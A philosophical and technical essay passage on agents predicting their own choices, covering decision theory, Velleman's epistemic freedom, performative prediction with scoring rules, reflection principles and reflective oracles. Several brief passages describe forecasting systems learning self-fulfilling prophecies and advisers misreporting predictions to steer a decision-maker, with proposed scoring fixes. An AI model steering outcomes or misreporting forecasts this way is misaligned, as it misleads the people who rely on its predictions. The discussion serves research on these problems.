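Levi's version leads to certainty. Suppose the diner prefers red, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders red. At any price below $10, her best plan is to buy the ticket and order red, and even at $10 she loses nothing. Her betting rate is therefore 1, so if it measures her probability, she is certain that she will order red. White is then no longer a serious possibility, and by the weak thesis it is not one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, so an agent's only options would be the rational ones, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has a probability for ordering red while she deliberates.

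Levi concedes that his argument does not show that such probabilities are incoherent. An agent could have them if they played no part in its bets or other decisions, but he thinks they would then be useless.

### The replies

Rabinowicz objects that the diner in Spohn's betting argument should buy the first ticket only if she is certain that she will then order red, which requires her to be certain of her own rationality. That would conflict with the weak thesis, because she would already know that she won't choose the worse option.

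Against Levi, he argues that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order red does not show what the ticket is worth to her on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if she doubts that she will change lanes. Levi answers that buying the ticket and ordering red is a single option under the diner's control, so she cannot doubt that she will order red if she takes it. If she considers the ticket separately, she is no longer deliberating about the wine. This reply is fair for Levi's own scenario, but it doesn't show that every probability has to be a betting rate.

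Rabinowicz rejects that assumption. He accepts that agents have no betting rates for their current options, because offering a bet on an option changes how likely they are to choose it. But the same problem arises outside deliberation. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop sharply. That doesn't mean he has no degree of belief now. Eriksson and Rabinowicz conclude in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013) that such interference prevents us from interpreting a degree of belief as a betting rate.

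Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not interfere with the agent's choice. The agent agrees to a price and a prize before learning whether it will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If it has no idea which, the agreement gives it no motive to act either way. He shows that an agent that judges agreements by their worst expected result will accept this one only if the price divided by the prize equals its probability for the act. Complete uncertainty of this kind is rare, so the bet has little practical use, but it shows that a probability for one's own act can still be connected to betting.

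Hájek objects to Levi's step from rationality to certainty. An agent can be sure that it will choose rationally before it has worked out which choice is rational. This is a strong objection, since agents usually deliberate in order to work out what to do.

Hájek also lists awkward consequences of the strong thesis. You may have a probability today for ordering red wine next Tuesday. When you open the menu on Tuesday, you have to lose that probability, although you have learned nothing that undermines it, and you can have it again once you have decided. The thesis also rules out some probabilities for things other than your own choices. Suppose a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he can't have a probability for her worrying, because it would also be his probability for going to Iraq.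 Defenders of the thesis can accept all this, as Hájek acknowledges, but it is a lot to accept in order to exclude probabilities that may do no harm.

James Joyce argued in 2002 that they do no harm. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, sets out his reasoning. The expected value of an act A is

Exp(A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) · u(A, S)

To evaluate an act A, one multiplies the probability of each possible state of the world, given that the agent does A, by the value of doing A in that state, and then adds up the results. The agent's probability for doing A doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't affect the result. Joyce agrees with Levi and Spohn that "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is bad reasoning, but he thinks decision theory avoids it without forbidding agents to assign probabilities to their own acts.

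Hájek points out an exception in causal decision theory, where an agent needs probabilities for the facts that determine what its acts would cause. If the agent thinks these facts are correlated with what it will do, its probabilities for them depend on its probabilities for its own acts. The act probabilities can then affect the expected values even though they do not appear in the formula.

### An agent that defies predictions

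Askell finds another exception in agents that care about the predictions themselves. In the example, researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy. Their test subject, Bob, is a rebel who doesn't do an act if somebody gives it a probability of at least 50%, and does it if they give it less. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

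Three assumptions conflict here: that the machine is always accurate, that Bob always defies a prediction he sees, and that he can use the machine's prediction when he chooses. Askell compares the case with the halting problem and the grandfather paradox. The halting problem asks for a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and the standard response is to deny that such a program exists. In the grandfather paradox, most people instead deny that a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. In Bob's case, she thinks we may have to accept that nobody can always predict an agent who sees the prediction, even with complete information about him. She doesn't find this especially worrying, since the prediction influences the choice it predicts.

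If Bob enjoys defying predictions, he commits no fallacy by asking what the machine has predicted. Joyce's formula allows this because a displayed prediction can be part of the state S. Gaifman's principle also allows it. Bob may consider the fact that the machine displayed the prediction, just as Eve may consider the fact that Cassandra made her remark, but he can't treat the prediction as evidence about his choice.

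The case is harder if Bob defies his own predictions. His forecast is then both an estimate of what he will do and a reason to do something else. Askell suggests that Bob may be unable to defy his predictions, because between forming an intention and acting on it he can't help predicting correctly what he will do. An agent with the chicken rule resembles Bob, but it defies only proofs about its own actions, and it never finds such a proof if its theory is sound.

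### Impossible, useless or harmless

Part of this dispute is about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that a deliberating agent can't have a probability for its own act if we define probabilities by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did. But that definition is trivial to extend so that the agent can have one, and Joyce's disagreement with his opponents depends on how he uses words such as "intention" and "belief". Levi's concession also suggests that the dispute is partly verbal. Nobody has shown these probabilities to be impossible without first assuming something about what a probability is for.

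Whether an agent may use predictions about itself in deliberation is a more substantial question. Vavova, replying to Hájek, describes the view as a ban on taking such predictions into account, which still allows the agent to have them. Rabinowicz gives one use that seems harmless, which is to spend less time on an option that the agent finds unattractive and is unlikely to choose. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds no good argument for a blanket ban, although it maintains that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still matters for people who expect to fall short. Some everyday uses are undisputed. Gaifman and Levi both allow you to predict a later choice, as when you stay away from a party because you expect to drink too much there.

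An agent still can't settle what to do merely by predicting it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict the walk, but you have not decided to take it. If you decide to go for a walk in the ordinary way, you also expect to go, but your expectation rests on your reasons for going rather than on evidence that you will.

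Whether the probabilities cause harm depends on how the agent uses them. A truthful agent's certainty that it will never write G causes harm only if the agent treats the truth of G as a reason to write G.

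## Making the statement true by choosing

Gaifman keeps an agent's forecasts of its own choice out of its reasons for choosing. The philosopher J. David Velleman holds almost the opposite view, that a decision is itself a forecast, which the agent makes true by adopting it. If he is right, an agent doesn't have to investigate some statements about its own output, because it can make them true by asserting them.

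### Epistemic freedom

*Epistemic freedom* (Velleman, 1989) describes someone who could give any of several incompatible answers to a question and would be right whichever they gave. Such a person has epistemic freedom about that question.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates the idea with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. If she comes to expect that she will stay up, this desire can give her enough extra motivation to do so, and the same is true of going to bed. Tamsin knows this, so she could adopt either belief without fear of being wrong. For Velleman, the belief she adopts is her decision.

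The belief must also come from a desire for it to come true. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the example of an insomniac who lies awake because he believes that he will. His belief is self-fulfilling and he knows it, but he doesn't intend to stay awake.

Velleman thinks this freedom remains even when the evidence for one outcome is conclusive. Suppose a doctor announces where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse always does as the doctor says. Someone who knows the doctor well may be able to prove that the patient will go to the operating theatre. But the patient goes there because the doctor says so, and if the doctor had said "the X-ray room", that announcement would have been correct too.

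Epistemic freedom is compatible with determinism. Holton's *Free Will XV* quotes a passage in which Velleman calls the future causally open if the laws of nature and the present state of the world don't determine it, and epistemically open if they don't determine how one must describe it to be right. He thinks that people have epistemic openness and mistake it for causal openness.

### Commitments on the record

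Writing the self-affirming sentence H is enough to make it true, so no desire for self-knowledge is needed. Fernandes says that Joyce and Ismael view decisions similarly. For them, Tamsin's belief that she is deciding to go to bed is her decision, much as saying "I promise" is the act of promising.

Writing ¬H doesn't have the same effect, because the agent could still write H later. The agent must also refrain from writing H for as long as it runs. So H and ¬H give the agent epistemic freedom only if it can rely on itself to refrain.

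An agent that writes "Tomorrow I will output S" commits itself to outputting S the next day. Suppose S is "2 + 2 = 4", and on Monday the agent writes that it will output S on Tuesday. On Tuesday it reads its record and sees that Monday's entry will be false unless it outputs S. A truthful agent therefore outputs S. It could just as well have written on Monday that it would not output S on Tuesday, and then not done so. Truthfulness motivates the agent here as the desire for self-knowledge motivates Tamsin.

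The agent can safely commit to outputting S only if it will be able to write S truthfully. Suppose it writes on Monday that it will output "it is raining" on Tuesday, and Tuesday is dry. It must then either write a falsehood on Tuesday or make Monday's statement false. "Tomorrow I will output G" leads to a false entry whether or not the agent outputs G.

Adding a condition can help, as in "if it rains tomorrow, I will output S". Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that most intentions have unstated conditions. Petra intends to fly to Paris, but a volcanic eruption could prevent her, and she would choose not to go if she had the flu. Her friends take such conditions for granted, but an agent that must never write a falsehood has to write them down.

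Without these conditions, a commitment can fail. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example "I will go to the beach this evening". A tsunami might close the beach, or the speaker might catch a cold or not feel like going. The post concludes that such beliefs turn out true or false like any others. This is right about Monday's entry, which depends on what happens on Tuesday, although the agent has far more influence over its output than anyone has over the rain. The conclusion doesn't hold for H, which can't turn out false once the agent has written it.

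### Anscombe's two lists

G. E. M. Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) influenced much of this debate, held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe themselves. Marušić and Schwenkler use her example "I am going to fail this exam". A student might say this as an estimate based on evidence, because she hasn't studied. Or she might say it to express an intention, because she plans to fail, perhaps to impress someone. The answer to "Why?" is her evidence in the first case and her purpose in failing in the second.

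Anscombe also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in what he did. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

"On Tuesday I will output S" is like an item on a shopper's list, which the shopper acts to match. A report on Wednesday that S appeared is like an item on a detective's list of what the shopper bought, which must match what happened. A shopper who buys margarine instead of the butter on the list has not lied, but an agent that fails to output S on Tuesday leaves a permanent false statement in its record. A truthful agent that uses its record as a shopping list must therefore produce the outputs it listed.

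### The charge of wishful belief

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1971 that a belief needs adequate grounds before one adopts it. Fernandes develops this objection against Velleman. Before Tamsin decides, she doesn't have evidence both that she will go to bed and that she will stay up. She knows that either belief would be justified once she held it, but that doesn't justify adopting either one now.

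In an example Fernandes adapts from Rae Langton, Carlo always gets the Christmas present he believes he will get, because his mother, Tamsin, finds out what he expects and buys it. Yet he has no good reason to believe he will get a toy bear rather than some other toy, even after he learns how she chooses his presents. Holton describes a purer case, in which a box contains a card of whatever colour you believe it to be. It is hard to see how you could form a belief about the colour, or why you would be entitled to one.

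Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, compares Velleman's intentions with an example from William James. A climber can escape only by a dangerous leap that he has no evidence he can make. He will probably succeed if he is confident, but he will fall if he doubts himself. Langton also objects that Velleman's account implies that people are wrong about their own motives. If someone puts butter in a basket and is asked whether they did it in order to know what they were doing, they will say no, which is a mistake if Velleman is right.

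Velleman replies that a self-fulfilling belief can still be supported by evidence. Once Tamsin believes that she will go to bed, her belief and her knowledge of its effect are together good evidence that she will, though she doesn't have this evidence until she forms the belief. This explains well why she wouldn't be making a mistake, but it supports both beliefs equally, so it gives her no reason to adopt either rather than wait.

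Marušić and Schwenkler argue that some beliefs don't need evidence for their truth. For example, because Petra thinks a trip to Paris is worth making, she believes that she will fly there, and her belief helps to create that truth instead of reflecting it. Her reason for flying justifies the belief, but a reason for having the belief, such as a prize for anyone who believes that they will fly, would not.

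This reply works well for Carlo and the coloured card, because neither case involves an action whose merits one could weigh. But it makes self-fulfilment much less important. Because flying is up to her, Petra may conclude that she will fly, and the belief's effect on her behaviour adds little to her grounds for that conclusion.

Fernandes reaches a related conclusion using the example of Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. He is also too frightened to form that belief, and he knows it. The belief would be self-fulfilling, but swimming doesn't seem like an option to him. So Velleman has to assume that agents seem able to form the relevant beliefs at will, which is close to the apparent freedom he set out to explain.

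The objection is much weaker against an agent that writes sentences, because writing is an action it can take at will. A truthful agent needs its entries to be true, and it knows before writing H that H would be true.

Some agents might follow a stricter rule and write only what they have already established. They can still write H if they first decide to, because they can then expect H to be on the record and so have grounds for it before writing it. The LessWrong post defends this order for people too, since the speaker believes he will go to the beach because he has decided to go. One reader of the post adds that agents that base their decisions on beliefs about those decisions run into the kind of traps that Löb's theorem creates.

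### Choosing between statements that would all be true

The agent can't decide between writing "tomorrow I will output S" and "tomorrow I will not output S" by asking which is true, because either would be true if the agent kept its word. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that the agent should instead ask which outcome is worth bringing about. Demski's post *FixDT* (2023) presents a formal version of this idea. The agent considers only fixed points, which are beliefs that would still be accurate after their own effects, and picks the one with the best expected outcome.

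An agent that cares only about accuracy may still favour one outcome. Suppose it publishes a probability p that it will say "yes" tomorrow. Its penalty is the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if it says "yes" and p² if it doesn't. If the actual chance of "yes" is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second how unpredictable the answer is. Suppose the agent says "yes" with probability 0.3 if it has published a number below one half, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 are both accurate. But the expected penalty is 0.21 for the first forecast and 0.09 for the second, so the agent publishes 0.9 and probably says "yes".

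The agent prefers 0.9 only because it makes the answer easier to predict. The penalties would be the same even if "yes" meant abandoning an important task. Stuart Armstrong warned in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system trained only to predict well, and the worry that it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

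### When the accurate forecast scores worst

In the last example, the agent influenced the outcome but still published an accurate forecast. Suppose instead that the agent reads the forecast p on its record and says "yes" with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. With this small change, the forecast is inaccurate unless p = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the only solution is p = 0.5.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of "yes" | Penalty from inaccuracy | Penalty from unpredictability | Expected penalty |
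|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected penalty is 0.20 + 0.20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, the only accurate forecast. An agent that minimises this penalty therefore publishes 0 or 1, although the actual chance is then 0.2 or 0.8. A truthful agent can't do this, because "the probability that I will say 'yes' is 1" would be false.

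The agent in this example has only partial control over tomorrow's answer. If it could commit fully to an answer, it could publish a forecast of 1, say "yes" and have no error. If its forecast had no effect on its answer, publishing the actual chance would minimise the expected penalty.

Whether the accurate forecast has the lowest expected penalty depends partly on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. If the chance of "yes" is 0.3 + 0.4p, the accurate forecast is again 0.5, but now it has the lowest expected penalty. But weak influence can still favor an inaccurate forecast. If the chance is 0.2 + 0.2p, the accurate forecast is 0.25, but a forecast of about 0.17 has the lowest expected penalty, and it makes the actual chance about 0.23.

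### Repairing the score

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the actual probability. This holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the worry about AI systems whose predictions affect outcomes to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke, and the term "performative prediction" to Perdomo and colleagues in 2020.

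*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) shows that forecasts which maximise the expected score are generally inaccurate when they affect the outcome. Switching to another familiar rule doesn't solve the problem. The logarithmic rule gives an unlimited penalty for assigning probability zero to something that happens, so the agent in the example no longer publishes 0 or 1. But the forecasts with the highest expected score are about 0.165 and 0.835, while the actual chances are about 0.30 and 0.70 respectively.

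For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that some payment rules make the forecasts with the highest expected payment as close to accurate as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. An exponential rule works in the example. The agent receives e^(Kp)(1 − p + 1/K) if it says "yes" and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it doesn't, where K is a large number. The expected payment is e^(Kp)(q − p + 1/K). With q = 0.2 + 0.6p, this is highest at p = 0.5 + 1.5/K, so the agent publishes 0.55 if K is 30 and 0.505 if K is 300.

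The rule works because the stakes rise so steeply with p that the penalty for a small inaccuracy soon exceeds any gain from predictability. But when K is 30, the difference between the two payments is about ten trillion times larger for a forecast of 1 than for a forecast of 0, so the rule would be hard to implement. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule gives the same guarantee for questions with more than two possible answers.

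An agent can also reach the accurate forecast by ignoring its own influence. Suppose it publishes 0, finds that the chance of "yes" was 0.2, publishes 0.2 the next day, finds that the chance was 0.32, and so on. Each correction removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5. The agent never considers which forecast would make its answer easiest to predict, so it has no reason to move towards 0 or 1.

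Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed hiding some forecasts and scoring only the hidden ones. A hidden forecast can't influence anything, so the forecaster has no reason to steer the outcome. However, the forecasts then describe only days when nobody reads them. If the agent says "yes" with probability 0.2 when it finds no forecast on its record, the best forecast is 0.2, but on days when the agent reads that forecast, the chance of "yes" is 0.32.

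Another approach is to ask an adviser what would happen after each possible forecast, and let someone else choose which one to publish. An honest adviser would report that the chance of "yes" after a forecast of p is 0.2 + 0.6p, and the publisher would choose 0.5. But an adviser who earns more for accurate predictions would prefer the publisher to choose 0 or 1, where the answer is easier to predict, and might misreport the chances to get that choice. According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that such conditional predictions can't in general lead a decision maker to the best action. Chen and colleagues showed a year later that advisers will be accurate if the decision maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance.

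*Joint Scoring Rules* avoids the need for random choices by having several advisers compete. With two advisers, each receives its own score minus the other's. An easily predictable outcome then raises both scores and gives neither an advantage, so the advisers no longer gain by steering the choice.

### Theories that make their predictions come true

*From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (Pavlovic and Pavlovic, 2023) studies whole theories that affect what they describe. In one example, a social network has to convince its first users that more than half of their friends have already joined. The claim is false at first, but it becomes true if enough people believe it.

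Their first result is that if events depend on which explanation people hold, some explanation correctly predicts what happens when people hold it. Let t(e, x, a) be what happens in state x, given input a, if people hold explanation e. Explanations are programs in a language that can describe every process in question, and running an explanation gives its prediction. The proof has four steps:

1. For any program d, let d* be the program that results from building d itself and the current state x into d as fixed inputs.
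2. Consider the process that takes d, x and a, and returns t(d*, x, a).
3. The language contains a program T for this process.
4. Let e be T*. Running e on input a means running T on T, x and a. By step 2, the result is t(T*, x, a), which is t(e, x, a).

So the prediction of e is exactly what happens if people hold e. The proof uses the same trick as the diagonal lemma.

The second result is that for any process that changes over time, there is an explanation that correctly predicts every output and also predicts which explanation will fit after each change. Pavlovic and Pavlovic call such explanations testable but unfalsifiable. They suggest that AI systems could become deluded by steering their beliefs into a state that no later observation can overturn.

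Both results assume a universal interpreter, a single process that can run every description in the language. Pavlovic and Pavlovic postulate one for their general setting rather than construct it, and they have tested their constructions only on toy examples. Programming languages have universal interpreters, but programs written in them may run forever. If people always do the opposite of what an explanation predicts, as the rebel Bob does, the program from step 4 never produces a prediction. The theorem still holds, but only because neither the program nor the process it describes gives an answer.

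The results also show only that such explanations exist, although Pavlovic and Pavlovic say that automated learners are likely to converge on them. An explanation that correctly predicts every output may be true. It would be a delusion only if it were wrong about something that never shows up in the outputs, or if its believers kept changing the world, or the meanings of their words, to fit it.

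## Answering with a probability

Suppose the agent now expresses degrees of belief by writing a number between 0 and 1 on its record for each sentence, and it can read those numbers. Somebody gives it the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", and asks how likely W is to be true. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents W as a probabilistic counterpart of Gödel's sentence.

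| The agent's answer | Is W true? | What an agent that knows its answer should believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.30 | No | 0 |
| 0.31 | No | 0 |

No other answer works either. Any number below 0.3 makes W true, so the answer should have been 1, and any number from 0.3 upwards makes W false, so the answer should have been 0. If the agent only wanted to minimise its squared error, it would write 0.30, for a penalty of 0.09, since any lower number would give a penalty above 0.49. But it would then know that W is false while giving W a probability of 0.30.

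In an earlier example, publishing p made the chance of "yes" 0.2 + 0.6p. This chance changes continuously, from above p when p is 0 to below p when p is 1, so it must equal p somewhere in between. That value of p is an accurate answer. With W, the chance is 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so it jumps from above p to below p at 0.3 without ever equaling p.

An accurate answer is possible if the agent is slightly uncertain about its exact output. Suppose the agent aims at a number m, and the recorded number differs from m by a uniformly random error of up to 0.01 in either direction. For m between 0.29 and 0.31, the chance that the recorded number is below 0.3 is (0.31 − m)/0.02, which falls from 1 to 0 as m rises. This chance equals m when m is about 0.3039, so that is the accurate answer. If the error is at most 0.001, the accurate answer is about 0.3004, and it approaches 0.3 as the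 error shrinks. The agent can then say that W has a probability of about 30%, because there is about a 30% chance that its recorded number is below 0.3.

### The reflection principle

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász applied this idea to a whole language. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their result in a blog post, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), as a loophole in a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski had proved that an expressive language can't contain a correct truth predicate for its own sentences, because one could use it to construct the Liar. One standard response is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors objected that this leaves many useful sentences undefined too, so they replaced the truth predicate with a probability.

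Let P(S) be the probability the agent actually assigns to S, and let Prob(S) be the expression for that number in the agent's language. W is then a sentence equivalent to Prob(W) < 0.3. The agent's probabilities must be coherent, meaning that we can assign weights to the ways things could be so that P(S) is the total weight of those in which S is true. Logical truths therefore get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and P(S) always equals P(S and R) + P(S and not R).

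An agent with coherent probabilities can still be wrong about what those probabilities are. For example, it could be certain of S and also certain that Prob(S) is not 1. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why we can't rule this out by requiring that P(S) lies between a and b exactly when the agent is certain that Prob(S) does. Take a sentence V that is equivalent to Prob(V) < 1. If P(V) is less than 1, the requirement makes the agent certain that Prob(V) is less than 1. The agent is then certain of V, so P(V) is 1. If P(V) is 1, the agent is certain of V and therefore certain that Prob(V) is less than 1, so the requirement makes P(V) less than 1.

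Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence S and all fractions a and b:

> If a < P(S) < b, then P(a < Prob(S) < b) = 1.

For W, this leaves one possible answer:

1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob(W) is above 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, so P(W) would be 0.
2. If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain that Prob(W) is below 0.3. It would then be certain of W, so P(W) would be 1.
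3. So P(W) is exactly 0.3.

Line 3 leads to no contradiction. The agent is certain that Prob(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every narrower interval around 0.3. But the principle does not determine whether Prob(W) is below 0.3. The agent gives that claim a probability of 0.3, as it should, because the claim is equivalent to W.

### What the fixed-point proof establishes

These steps show what P(W) must be if the principle holds, but not that any P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. To prove that such a P exists, the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about rules that permit a set of responses to each input. For W, permitting every response from 0 to 1 when the input is exactly 0.3 fills the gap. Since 0.3 is then a permitted response to itself, it is a fixed point.

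In the general proof, the inputs are all the coherent probability functions that are certain of the axioms of some consistent theory. The permitted responses to a function P are all the functions that are certain of every true statement of the form a < Prob(S) < b about P. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some input is one of its own permitted responses, provided that the set of inputs is suitable and the responses meet three conditions:

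- **Every input has a permitted response.** One can always interpret the symbol Prob as referring to P.
- **Averages of permitted responses are permitted.** If two functions are certain of a statement, so is any average of them.
- **Limits are permitted.** If a series of inputs approaches P and permitted responses to them approach Q, then Q is a permitted response to P. This holds because a strict inequality that is true of P is also true of any function close enough to P.

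A function that is one of its own permitted responses is certain of every such statement about itself, which is the reflection principle. The principle uses < rather than ≤ because of the last condition. A sequence of numbers below 0.3 can approach 0.3, so "at least 0.3" can be true of the limit without being true of any number in the sequence.

The proof shows that such a function exists, but it gives no method for calculating one and does not show that there is only one.

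### What the agent cannot know about itself

With this solution, the agent gives up exact knowledge of its own probabilities. By the same reasoning as for W, it must give V a probability of 1, so it is certain that Prob(V) is less than 1, which is false. It is also certain that Prob(V) is greater than 0.99, greater than 0.999, and so on, yet no ordinary number is both less than 1 and greater than every fraction below 1.

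*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent function that satisfies the reflection principle gives probability zero to the numbers in its theory being just the ordinary ones. The proof relies on countable additivity, the rule that if each of infinitely many claims is certain, it is certain that they are all true. Without that rule, one can define probabilities that satisfy a version of the principle and are about ordinary numbers only.

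One participant in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought the loss of exactness was modest, and compared it to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal. This is reasonable for most purposes, but it applies less well to an agent that keeps a record of its answers. Such an agent can write "0.3" next to W and read it back, and if it believes the record, it knows that W is false. The 2013 solution works for such an agent only if it doesn't look up the last digits of its own answer or doesn't fully believe them.

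The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. Suppose it were certain of this and of its own coherence. It is already certain that Prob(V) is less than 1. From the principle, it could infer that it is certain of that claim and therefore of V. That would mean Prob(V) is 1, so the agent would be certain of a contradiction.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves that adding the rule "if I am certain of S, I am certain that I am certain of S" to a small set of basic axioms makes them inconsistent. This rule is the probabilistic counterpart of known reporting, one of the conditions for Löb's theorem. The contradiction arises because making the rule an axiom also makes the agent certain of the rule itself. As the paper points out, the rule may still be true of some agents that satisfy the basic axioms.

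Christiano originally aimed to let an agent trust its successors despite the Löbian obstacle. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares report that the 2013 system runs into what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some time, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or leave the decision to its unchanged self the next day. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it doesn't need to press it today. The agent reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. An agent that could not trust its future reasoning would have pressed it at once.

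The reflection principle doesn't prevent spurious reasoning about actions either. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggested a version of the five-and-ten problem with a sentence Y equivalent to Prob(Y) < 0.1, so that P(Y) is 0.1. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if Y is false and nothing if Y is true, so the second should be worth 9 on average. But if the agent is sure it won't take the second action, the principle doesn't seem to constrain what it believes would happen if it did. It can believe Y would then probably be true, value the action at less than 5, and reject it for that reason. Another reader had found similar problems and thought the principle was too weak for this use.

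### Reflective oracles

A different solution makes the output random, so there is no exact answer that the agent fails to know. Benya Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, considers a machine that asks an oracle whether it will output "heads" or "tails" and then outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. No oracle can always give this machine a definite and correct answer. Designers usually avoid the problem by letting an oracle answer questions only about machines that can't consult it. Fallenstein instead borrows a solution from game theory.

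In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they don't. Whatever the two choices are, the loser would have won by switching. But if both players toss fair coins, neither can improve their chances by doing anything else. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

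Fallenstein's oracle answers queries about two sentences that can't both be true. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the sentences might be "it outputs 1 with probability below one half" and "it outputs 1 with probability above one half". The rule is:

- If the first sentence is true, the oracle answers "below".
- If the second sentence is true, the oracle answers "above".
- If neither is true, the oracle answers at random, and the rule allows any probability for each answer.

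Each sentence must also be robust, meaning that if it is true, it stays true after any small enough change in the oracle's probabilities. A claim that a probability is above one half is robust, but a claim that it is exactly one half is not.

Now take a program that asks this question about itself and does the opposite. If the oracle answers "above", the program outputs 0, and if it answers "below", the program outputs 1. If the oracle answers "above" with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

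1. Suppose 1 − q is above one half. The oracle must then always answer "above", so q is 1 and 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose 1 − q is below one half. The oracle must then always answer "below", so q is 0 and 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is exactly one half, and so is q.

In the third case, neither sentence is true, so the rule allows the oracle to give each answer with probability 0.5. If the threshold is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers "above" 70% of the time.

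A program that does what the oracle predicts, like the self-affirming sentence H, has more than one solution. It can output 1 always, never or exactly half the time. The rule does not determine which, just as accuracy alone did not determine which of several self-fulfilling forecasts to make.

Fallenstein proves that such an oracle exists, again using Kakutani's theorem. The robustness requirement serves the same purpose as the strict inequalities in the reflection principle.

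Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, used oracles of this kind to build agents that choose by causal decision theory and treat other agents as part of the environment. When these agents play against each other, they play a Nash equilibrium, and the randomness in their strategies comes from the oracle's answers. Fallenstein acknowledged that the oracle in effect selects the equilibrium if a game has several, and that two such agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two FairBots with large enough budgets would cooperate in that game.

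Giving up determinism is harder for a truthful agent than for a player of Matching Pennies. The program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the answers "above one half" and "below one half" are both false. The oracle may give either answer, but a truthful agent could record neither.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction is a method a computer can carry out, though with weaker guarantees. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them over time.

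The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market. For each sentence, traders can buy and sell a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price today is 40 cents, the agent's probability today is 0.4. The traders are programs that look for patterns in the prices. For example, if the market kept underpricing true sentences of some recognisable kind, a trader could buy them all and make money indefinitely. A logical inductor is a market in which no trader that runs in a reasonable time and risks only a limited amount can make an unlimited profit.

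Traders' orders must change gradually as the price changes. A trader may buy more as a price falls, but it can't jump from buying to selling at an exact price. The algorithm combines the traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences are true. Because the orders have no jumps, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the algorithm can search for a close enough approximation.

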